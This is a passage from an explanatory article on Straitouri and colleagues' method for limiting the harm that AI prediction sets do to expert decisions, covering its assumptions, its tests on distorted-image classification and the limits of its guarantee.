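With 999 records and a limit of 1%, k can be at most 9. With 99 records, k must be zero. Larger values of t also satisfy the limit, so the designer can choose whichever gives the best accuracy.

No experiment can verify the stronger assumption, because it concerns what the same expert would have done with a different list. A weaker version is that shortening the list, while keeping the right answer on it, doesn't lower experts' chance of success. Experiments can test this version, but assuming it gives only a range for the harm, not a single figure. The upper end of the range includes every case where the expert is wrong alone and the right answer is on the list. A list of every possible answer can't harm anyone, but for one set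 of images the upper end would still be about 23%, because people working alone were wrong that often.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on distorted photographs that people sorted into 16 categories. One dataset contained 32,431 answers from 145 people working alone, and another contained 194,407 answers from 2,751 people using prediction sets. The method usually kept harm below the chosen limit, assuming the stronger condition held. The system caused some harm on average at every setting of t below 1, and harm exceeded a 1% limit at the settings with the highest accuracy.

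The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the old ones and the recorded answers are correct. It also counts every mistake equally, so missing a cancer counts no more than confusing two mild rashes. Because the limit applies to the average, a 1% limit would allow harm in 10% of cases for a group that makes up a tenth of patients, provided nobody else was harmed.
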